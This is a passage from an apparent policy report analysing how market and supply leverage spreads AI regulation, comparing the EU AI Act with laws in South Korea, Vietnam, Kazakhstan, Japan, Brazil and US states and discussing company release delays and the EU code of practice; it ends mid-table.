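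The ratings have clearly changed what regulators do, and better oversight should prevent crashes, but the ratings' effect on accidents remains unproven. Countries whose regulators do well in ICAO's audits tend to have fewer accidents, but they are also richer and have newer aircraft and better airports. Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable because fatal accidents are rare. Suppose a country's airlines make 300,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights, or three a decade on average. Halving the risk would lower the average to 1.5. But a country that changed nothing would still have about a one-in-five chance of having at most one fatal accident in the next decade, and a country that halved its risk would have about the same chance of having at least three.

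### When leverage changes conduct

These cases suggest four conditions under which market leverage is likely to produce substantive compliance.

| Condition | Thai banks | Agents in tax havens | Agents in the United States | Aviation regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe conduct | Poorly, because the value of a loan is a matter of judgement | Partly, where agents need a licence and keep files | Poorly, because agents need no licence | Well, through files, interviews and visits |
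| Outsiders check repeatedly | Thailand published no assessments | Every ten years or so, and more often after listing | Every ten years or so | Again before a rating is restored |
| Outsiders can withdraw access | Yes, but the IMF feared causing a panic | Yes, or governments believe so | No | Yes, for new routes |
| Someone at home gains | Weak banks stood to lose most | Banks and agents that need foreign business | Few organised groups | Airlines that want to expand |
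| Result | Mock compliance | Best record in the experiment | Among the worst | Regulators changed how they worked |

Observing compliance matters most where the regulated business holds the information, as with bank loans or an AI developer's internal tests. The threat to withdraw access works only if the outsider is willing to carry it out, and an outsider that would suffer from the disruption may prefer not to look closely. Domestic groups that benefit from the rules matter because they keep pressing for compliance between inspections.

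Cost also affects the outcome and is another possible explanation for the contrast within Thailand. Hiring inspectors costs much less than closing a large part of the banking system, so the government might have reformed aviation more thoroughly than banking even if outsiders could have checked both equally easily.

Supporting a rule abroad also does not guarantee compliance at home. The United States helped to write the standard on company ownership and pressed other countries to follow it, but American incorporation agents largely ignored it. Small tax havens that had no part in writing the standard followed it better because foreign governments could hurt them.

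### EU members after accession

The conditions come from the same cases they explain, so they need a test on other cases. Countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards offer one, because the EU lost much of its leverage over them when they joined. Before accession, the European Commission reviewed each candidate regularly, and existing members could delay its entry. Afterwards, the Commission could still take a country to court and seek fines, but EU treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member. If these countries had complied because of the EU's leverage, their compliance should have fallen after they joined.

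The new member states kept up formal compliance after they joined the EU. The political scientist Ulrich Sedelmeier compared the Commission's legal cases against member states in the first years after 2004 and found that the new members broke EU law less often than most of the old ones and settled disputes faster. He attributed this partly to the offices they had built before accession to turn EU rules into national law. Leverage can therefore leave behind staff and routines that continue to work after the pressure ends.

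But those cases mostly concern whether a country passed the right law on time. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib studied how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia applied EU rules on working time and equal treatment at work. All four had generally written the rules into national law, but courts and labour inspectorates often failed to enforce them, and few employees or campaigners used them. Falkner and Treib called this a world of "dead letters" and put Ireland and Italy in the same group, so accession pressure was not the only cause. This resembles the cookie figures, in which regulators in newer member states brought far fewer cases.

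Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 with unfinished reforms of their courts and anti-corruption agencies, so the Commission kept monitoring both until 2023. It could not take membership back, but other governments kept the two countries out of the passport-free Schengen area for years, partly because of concerns about these reforms.

Hungary and Poland met the EU's democratic criteria before joining in 2004, but Hungary's government weakened the independence of its courts after 2010 and Poland's did so after 2015. Since the EU could no longer withhold membership, it withheld money. In December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary over corruption and public contracts. Earlier that year Poland, hoping to unlock its own EU funds, had replaced a disputed chamber for disciplining judges with another, a change critics called cosmetic. The Commission cleared the way for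 most of Poland's funds in February 2024, after voters had replaced the government and the new one had presented a plan to restore the courts' independence.

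## AI laws outside Europe and what they have borrowed

The EU could refuse membership to Hungary and Poland while they were candidates, and it could refuse Japan and South Korea easy access to European data. The AI Act gives the EU no similar benefit to offer or withhold from governments. The Act binds anyone who supplies an AI system to the European market, wherever they are based, and it reaches a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. But it has no equivalent of the adequacy decisions that ease data transfers, so a country that copied it word for word would gain no advantage for its exporters.

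A company in Seoul that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, can receive applicants' data from a European client without the usual contractual clauses because of the EU's adequacy decision for South Korea. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the company will have to document, assess and register its software and appoint a representative in the EU. It would have to do all this even if Korean law were identical, so the Act gives it no reason to ask the Korean parliament for a European-style law.

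### The levers that remain

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system. The political scientist Ben Crum calls this essentially self-certification in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025). Independent testing is required mainly for products that already needed it, such as medical devices, and for some biometric systems.

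The Act lets a foreign body do this testing if its country has an agreement with the EU. The EU already has such agreements with several countries for other products. Most let a laboratory in the partner country certify goods against EU rules even if the partner's own rules differ, so they put no pressure on the partner's parliament to change its laws.

The agreement with Switzerland goes further and treats many Swiss product rules as equivalent to the EU's, which makes it the closest thing to an adequacy decision for products. The EU has used it as leverage. In May 2021, after Switzerland walked away from talks on a broader treaty, the EU declined to update the chapter on medical devices. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU, although Switzerland had already rewritten its rules to match the EU's. If the EU added AI to such agreements, other governments would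 have some reason to copy the Act, but the Swiss case suggests that a matching law would not be enough to secure recognition.

Technical standards may spread European rules further than treaties do. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and open to human oversight but does not say how accurate or what kind of oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the details, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. A foreign regulator could adopt the same standards without a new law. Crum points out that both bodies coordinate with transatlantic and global networks, so people outside Europe also influence the standards.

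Trade and membership treaties strongly affect a few countries. CEPA reports that Norway is writing the Act into its own law as a member of the European Economic Area. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the nine candidates for EU membership make twelve countries whose treaty ties to the EU would be enough to explain adopting the Act. But the digital trade agreements that the EU has negotiated with Singapore and South Korea deal with matters such as data flows and do not require either country to adopt an AI law.

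### What other governments enacted

| Country | Status | Resembles the EU's approach | Left out or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Extra duties for riskier uses; transparency | No bans, compulsory outside audits or large fines |
| Japan | In force since 2025 | Very little | No risk levels or penalties |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Risk levels; some banned uses | Adds a scale of autonomy |
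| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk levels, company roles, conformity assessment | Simpler; no right for officials to see source code |
| Brazil | Bill passed the Senate in December 2024; the lower house postponed its vote | Risk levels | Senators weakened some high-risk duties |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Left most details to later regulations |

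South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act less than five months after the EU's came into force, though Korean legislators had been working on AI bills since 2020. It covers "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of high-impact systems review the risks themselves, and CEPA notes that outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice, more than 30,000 times as much. CEPA attributes the difference to the government's wish to build up Korean AI companies, which the act also supports with tax breaks and research money.

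South Korea has not yet begun to impose even the small fines in its AI Basic Act. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (김, 2026) reports that the grace period ends in January 2027 and that the employers' federation wants a longer one because the detailed criteria are not final. Amazon's cloud business has praised this gentle start as a model for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026), but the law regulates Amazon, which has obvious reasons to prefer guidance to penalties.

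Korean legislators are already revising the act, mostly with their own ideas. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would require companies to decide in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. A third would ease labelling rules for simple edits such as colour correction. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend this act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with a separate law for defence (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

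Japan took almost nothing from the EU. Its parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate abuses and give advice, but it has no fines. Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law* calls this an innovation-first approach. The government worried that Japan lagged in AI use and investment, and thought existing laws could deal with most harms. Japan had bargained hard for an EU data adequacy decision, so its indifference to the AI Act is good evidence that rewards affect whether countries adopt EU rules.

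### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam followed the EU most closely. The law firm Baker McKenzie calls Vietnam's AI law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", and Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says Vietnam borrowed many of the concepts from the EU's AI Act.

The text of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mostly supports the view that it borrowed from the EU. It defines a provider as whoever offers an AI system under their own name or brand, even if someone else built it, and a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", except for personal purposes. Both definitions are the EU's with small changes. The definition of an AI system is also nearly identical, down to the phrase "adaptiveness after deployment", but this is weaker evidence of borrowing because the EU took much of its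 own definition from the OECD. Translators may also have used the EU's English wording, which would exaggerate the resemblance.

Vietnam simplified the risk scale it borrowed from the EU. Tilleke & Gibbins' *A Closer Look at Vietnam’s New AI Law* (2026) explains that the EU's four risk levels include banned uses, whereas Vietnam lists its bans separately and sorts lawful systems into three levels. Providers classify their own systems and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which an outside body must carry out if the system is on the prime minister's list for compulsory certification. In July 2026 the government published a list of 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of ’high-risk’ AI systems* (2026).

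Some of Vietnam's changes to the EU model protect companies, and others protect the state. EU regulators can demand a high-risk system's source code in some circumstances, but Vietnam's law says that providers need not disclose source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. This may be because Vietnam wants foreign investment, or because the Pacific trade pact it belongs to limits demands for source code. The law bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. It also bans disabling the mechanisms that let people supervise and stop an AI system, a rule that is closer to AI safety than anything on the EU's list of bans. Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* finds more emphasis on digital sovereignty, meaning national control over technology and data, in Vietnam's law than in the EU's act.

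Time pressure probably explains much of the copying. According to Baker McKenzie, Vietnam put AI principles into a digital technology industry law in mid-2025, and less than three months later it was rushing out a separate AI bill to replace them. Drafters with so little time had good reason to start from an existing text, as Chinese drafters did with the GDPR. When Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025, the EU's AI Act was 18 months old and nobody had yet complied with its high-risk duties, so Vietnam cannot have learned from their results. This fits the definition of emulation that researchers use for privacy laws, and it took less time than the 3.5 years between the closest pairs of those laws.

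Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law on 17 November 2025 (EY, 2025). Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, describe it as the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan* lists three risk levels, as in Vietnam, and bans on subliminal manipulation and on exploiting people's age, health or social position, as in the EU. The law also classifies systems by autonomy and requires high-risk systems in critical sectors to meet the information-security requirements for state systems. Kazakhstan sells Europe mostly oil and metals, so access to the European AI market is an unlikely motive for the law.

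### Bills that stalled

Brazil's bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. It also tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, according to law professor Marco Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). Industry persuaded senators to weaken some provisions on high-risk systems before the bill reached the lower house. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, said that the text was still being drafted and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

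Canada's government proposed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, when the EU's act was still a draft. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Passing their AI bills would not have gained Brazil or Canada any market access, and both had industries that wanted lighter rules.

CEPA reports that Peru has two AI laws that follow the EU's model and seventeen more bills, but doubts that the country has the regulators to apply them.

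### American states and the federal government

In May 2024, Colorado passed the American law closest to the EU's high-risk rules. It required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination. American lawyers have described it as influenced by the EU, according to Almada, but its purpose was narrower, since it did not cover product safety. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. A Texas legislator proposed a similar law in late 2024, but the version that passed in June 2025 mostly prohibits intentionally harmful uses. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers draw more on the companies' own safety frameworks than on EU law.

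The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and named Colorado's as an example. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that officials considered burdensome. This conditional funding resembles market leverage, but the order used it to stop rules from spreading.

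### How many laws, and how fast

The number of general AI laws depends on the definition. Under a strict definition, only South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, outside the EU and the countries tied to it by treaty, have national AI laws that already impose enforceable duties on companies in many sectors. A looser definition would add Japan, Peru and Taiwan, whose 2025 law mainly instructs the government. Greenleaf's count of privacy laws uses a similarly loose definition.

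The EU adopted the AI Act two and a half years ago, in June 2024, and there are now four AI laws by the strict definition, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. Two and a half years after Sweden passed its privacy law in 1973, only the United States had followed. If three more countries pass an AI law every two and a half years, there will be about 11 by mid-2032, eight years after the AI Act, compared with 10 privacy laws eight years after Sweden's.

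AI laws should be spreading faster than privacy laws did in the 1970s, when there was no model law to copy and few governments had a regulator for computers. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and most governments now have digital ministries. Assuming 240 jurisdictions, as for privacy laws, and leaving out the EU's 27 members, three adoptions in two and a half years give a yearly chance of adoption of about 0.6%, or 1.1% by the looser count. That is close to the rate for privacy laws in the 1970s (0.4%) and 1990s (1%), and well below their rate since 2020 (7%). With so few AI laws, two or three more next year would change the AI figures a lot.

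If each EU member counts separately, 30 countries have an AI law. Privacy laws did not reach that number until the 1990s. The difference arises because the EU can legislate for all its members at once, which it could not do for privacy in 1973.

### What scholars expected

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford wrote that AI could be "the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Crum points out that the book was published before the EU agreed the final Act and does not mention ChatGPT or other large language models. Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast was more specific and has held up better, since only parts of the Act have spread to foreign laws. Other countries have adopted risk levels and some bans, and Vietnam has adopted compulsory conformity assessment, but none of the three countries has copied the large fines or the full set of duties for general-purpose models.

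Bradford expected EU rules to spread partly through exporters, which would lobby for the same rules at home once they had paid to meet them. So far, companies in South Korea and Brazil have lobbied for lighter rules instead. They have not yet had to pay to comply in Europe, so they have no investment to protect.

In March 2025, Almada gave several reasons to expect the Act to have less influence than the GDPR. Many countries lack the experts to apply rules on high-risk systems, and the Act may not be the strictest law everywhere, so obeying it would not guarantee compliance elsewhere. Companies may also resist, since they can sell Europeans a separate version, as may governments that want a policy of their own. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* by Charles Mok also stresses sovereignty, as countries seek their own models trained on their own languages. A government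 can want sovereignty and still copy the EU, as Vietnam did by adding provisions for its own ends.

In an article with Anca Radu, Almada raised a different worry, that the Act could spread and do harm. As Crum summarises their argument, the Act promises to protect fundamental rights but takes its method from product safety law, which is much narrower. Suppose 500 employers use the same hiring program, and it wrongly rejects 2% of the 1,000 qualified women who apply to each. A product safety check would consider how likely the program is to harm an applicant and how badly, and a small chance of losing one job may look acceptable. But the program has turned away 10,000 qualified women. A government that copies the European method might think it has dealt with discrimination when it has only checked product safety. Vietnam lists human rights among its risk criteria but leaves the first assessment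 to the provider.

CEPA reports a more practical objection from the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who thinks the Act is too much of a patchwork to copy. It combines product safety audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. By Crum's count, 44 of its 113 articles concern high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise, while a new office in the Commission supervises general-purpose models. That division makes sense for a union of 27 states but less so for a single country such as Kazakhstan.

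Crum doubts that any single standard will emerge. He argues that nobody knows yet which AI rules work, so the EU and other governments will watch one another and copy selectively. He calls this experimentalist governance, a term from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. He also argues that AI products are easy to adapt to different markets, because users can replace one model with another and most revenue will come from specific applications. This argument is more convincing for hiring software than for the most capable models, which a few companies train at great expense.

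Other governments could learn from experiments like South Korea's bill on AI agents. But they can learn only from rules that have been applied, and South Korea has fined nobody while the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI. The copying so far looks more like emulation than Crum's mutual learning.

### How the EU weakened its own lever

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU technology laws, in November 2025. Its changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. They delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, so they were not purely a retreat. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

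Laws that borrowed Europe's high-risk duties will apply them before Europe does. Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, and the National Assembly gave systems already in use 12 to 18 months to comply, so the last deadline is September 2027. Providers there will have to meet these duties three months before any provider in Europe does.

The delay also weakens European influence. Foreign companies that might have spent money on complying in 2026 can now wait, and some will hope for further delays. Foreign governments will have no European results to study until 2028 or later.

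American pressure was one cause of the EU's delay to the AI Act, though probably not the main one. In February 2025 the White House threatened tariffs against governments whose digital rules it considered unfair to American companies. Crum wrote that August that pressure from Washington and similar demands from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. CEN and CENELEC were also late with the standards, so companies would have had to obey rules whose details did not exist. Days after the Commission proposed the delay, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to looser digital rules, which suggests that he was pressing for more than the delay.

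Washington has applied similar pressure elsewhere. In a November 2025 joint statement that also set the terms for lower American tariffs, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules. The promise does not mention the AI Basic Act, but it gives the government another reason to be careful about fining foreign developers.

### Leverage held by suppliers

The Brussels Effect depends on a large group of buyers, but a country that controls something others need can also set conditions. For AI, that is mainly the United States, whose companies design the most advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Data centre operators could exceed the limits if they met American security standards. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply,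 and turned to separate deals. In November 2025 it approved the sale of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Companies can impose conditions as well. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The American and Emirati governments were involved in an agreement on how G42 would use American technology.

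A supplier's leverage depends on the buyer's next-best choice. Suppose a data centre would be worth $5 billion to its owner with American chips and $3 billion with the best alternative. The owner will accept conditions that cost up to $2 billion. If Chinese chips improve and the alternative is worth $4.5 billion, the owner will accept conditions that cost only up to $500 million. Export controls on chips therefore lose force as other countries learn to make the chips themselves.

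Mok describes American and Chinese plans that compete for the same buyers. In its July 2025 plan, the United States offers its "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to countries that join its AI alliance. In its plan, published three days later, China promises to share technology and support other countries' development. A government that can choose between them has less need to accept the conditions of either.

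Models give suppliers less control than chips do. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can close a customer's account, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, it can't take them back. Several of the best published models are Chinese, so a customer who dislikes an American developer's terms can often use one of those instead.

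The conditions on chips have so far concerned smuggling, theft and Chinese access. They do not require the buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to protect job applicants from discrimination. An American administration could add safety conditions to a chip licence, and inspectors could check some of them by visiting the data centre. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, and one aim of its action plan is to remove regulatory barriers.

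## Whether AI companies apply one region's rules everywhere

An American developer must follow the AI Act when it serves European customers, even if the US government opposes the law. Its users outside Europe get the same protection only if the developer chooses to extend it to them. As with the GDPR, that choice depends partly on whether a separate European version would cost more than extending the rule to everyone else. For AI, both costs depend mainly on whether the rule applies to the model or to the product built around it.

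### Duties on the model and duties on the product

A developer trains a large model once and serves it everywhere. Suppose it spends €5 million testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Australians and Germans use the same model, so the tests cover both and cost the same however many Australians use it. To limit the tests to Europe, the developer would have to train a second model for everyone else, which would cost far more than the tests.

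Customers who build on a developer's model give it another reason to meet European rules from the start. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast, notes that developers may want products derived from their models to satisfy certain EU requirements by default. For example, a Canadian start-up that hopes to sell in France will prefer a model that comes with the documents it needs.

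Other duties concern the product, and software can treat those differently in each country.

| Duty | Where the work happens | Cost of extending it beyond the EU | Can a company limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | On the model | Almost none | Not without a second model |
| Protecting the model against theft | In the developer's own systems | Almost none | No |
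| Technical documentation | Once for each model | Almost none | The developer can choose who reads it |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | In software around the model | Computing power for each request | Yes, but they would then protect Europeans poorly |
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | In the interface | Almost none | Yes |
| Hidden marks in AI-made images | When the system makes the image | Small | Partly, because images cross borders |
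| Human review of decisions | At the employer, bank or hospital | Staff time for each decision | Yes |
| Banned uses | In product settings and terms of use | Lost sales | Usually |

Tests protect people outside Europe only if the developer acts on the results there too. If the tests show that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks, the developer can train the model to refuse, which changes it for everyone. The developer can also add a filter that screens requests, and could apply it only to European connections. But an attacker elsewhere could then use the unfiltered version against a hospital in Lyon, so the developer would struggle to convince a regulator that the filter was adequate. Privacy rules seldom need to apply elsewhere to protect Europeans, because tracking an American shopper does not harm a German one.

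Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as automated, and deepfakes have needed a label, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Showing these notices to everyone or only to Europeans costs a company little, so the choice will probably depend on reputation and design taste. The same rules require machine-readable marks in AI-made content, which are harder to limit to Europe. An image made in Texas can appear on a German news site the same day, and the Act can apply when people in the EU use a system's output. Google began adding an invisible watermark to AI-generated images in 2023, before any European rule required it to.

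Extending human review beyond the EU is expensive. Suppose employers outside the EU use a hiring program on 10 million applicants a year, and a recruiter paid €30 an hour needs five minutes to check each result. At €2.50 a check, the reviews would cost €25 million a year. The program's maker could instead build the review step once, make it compulsory for jobs in the EU and leave it optional elsewhere. The EU's human review requirement does not start until December 2027, so companies have not yet had to make this choice.

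Bans on particular uses can also vary by country. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real people, the social network X said it would block Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing where this was illegal. It also stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people in this way for all users. Public anger had spread well beyond Europe, which may explain why X applied part of the restriction worldwide. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such fake nude images followed on 2 December, and Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, notes that it covers both the systems' providers and people who use them for this purpose.

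Chatbot companies already write different legal terms for different places. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found separate privacy policies for some regions, such as OpenAI's for Europe, and sections within policies for one country's residents, such as Anthropic's for Brazil. Meta publishes separate AI terms for the UK. Websites used the same methods to limit GDPR rights to Europeans.

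### Releasing late or not at all

A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Most of the well-known cases have been delays, which cost the company only the European income it misses while it waits.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Rules blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused its launch in June 2024, and it arrived 18 months after the American one | GDPR |
| OpenAI's Advanced Voice mode | Arrived in October 2024, about a month after the American launch | AI Act |
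| Apple Intelligence | Arrived in spring 2025, after a delay | Digital Markets Act |
| Google's AI Overviews | Reached eight member states in 2025, nine months after the United States | EU regulation in general |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | Meta withheld them in April 2025 | EU regulation in general |
| Apple's Siri AI | In June 2026 Apple said it would not ship with the new iPhone and iPad software | Digital Markets Act |

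The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* describe the first five cases. Both Apple cases concern the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms that does not address AI safety.

Companies have an interest in blaming regulation. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* claims that regulators rejected every solution Apple proposed, but *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) points out that the Commission's published answers give a rather different account. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac and Vision Pro. The EU has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's,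 so Apple's split almost exactly matched the law's coverage.

A larger comparison suggests that delays are uncommon and have become rarer. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days late, although developers there could build on it from the first day.

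The researchers used public sources to tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for training on personal data. Britain's data protection law is much like the EU's, so the researchers attribute the difference in delays to the EU's stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models.

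The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model. That result is weak, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies delayed no publicly released model in either market. Markeviciute (2026), reporting on the study for Euronews' partner EU Tech Loop, presented it as evidence that data protection rules were stalling AI adoption in Europe. That claim is hard to reconcile with the recent trend.

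Europeans' access to powerful AI models now depends partly on American decisions. Developers have released some of these models only to selected organisations. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that early access to Anthropic's Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and its widely available Fable model, and suggests that American security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than regulation does.

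### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act tells developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but gives few details. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in many of them, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter matters only to the few with the most advanced models.

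A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework explaining how it will manage risks throughout a model's life. Before release it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and base its decisions about developing, releasing or using the model on that judgment. It must also protect the model against theft, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents.

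Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories get more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

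Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, do not build models near the frontier, so the safety chapter requires little of them.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice. It called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" and said other parts of the AI Act and the code were harmful to innovation, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. Meta did not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

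No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list, though several have models that probably fall under the Act's strictest duties. These developers have little European business to lose directly. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a European market share of 0.03% for Chinese chatbots and more than 95% for American ones. This is consistent with the market leverage explanation, although the traffic figure leaves out companies that download Chinese models and run them on their own computers.

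Most of these practices predate the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, compared the code's measures with the companies' own frameworks. The OpenAI framework it used dated from April 2025 and the Anthropic one from May, both before the final code. Meta's was dated 14 July, four days before the company refused to sign. The experts who drafted the code could therefore borrow from company practice, and signatories would probably be doing much of what they now do worldwide even without the code.

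Manipulation is a better test of European influence because companies disagreed about it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, so signing the EU code committed it to assessing a risk it had recently given less priority. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, less than two months after signing. That framework covers Google's models wherever people use them, so the change may be a small de facto Brussels Effect, although Google's researchers had already studied manipulation for years.

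### What enforcement adds

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission can also arrange independent evaluations with access to source code. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

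Turnover-based fines can be very large for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Nagrath, whose think tank opposes the Act, gives Microsoft's 2025 revenue as $281.7 billion and its projected annual AI revenue as $13 billion. Three per cent of the total revenue is about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the projected AI revenue. Such fines give a company a strong reason to comply in Europe, but they don't make it cheaper to protect American users. They give it a reason to apply European rules elsewhere only if it fears that a mistake in separating its users will expose Europeans to the less strict version.

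If the Commission orders a developer to retrain a model, people everywhere may get the safer version, whereas an order to withdraw the model protects only Europeans. So far the AI Office has preferred talking with developers to issuing orders. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical discussions as the office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve.

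According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers concern models and procedures that the companies use everywhere, so any improvement could benefit people outside Europe. But the Commission does not have to publish what it learns, and regulators in Brazil or India would have to request the information themselves.

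### California, New York and one company document

American states have passed laws on the same models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills with the AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. The most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. New York's legislature also passed a stricter bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law.

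| | EU (Act and code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
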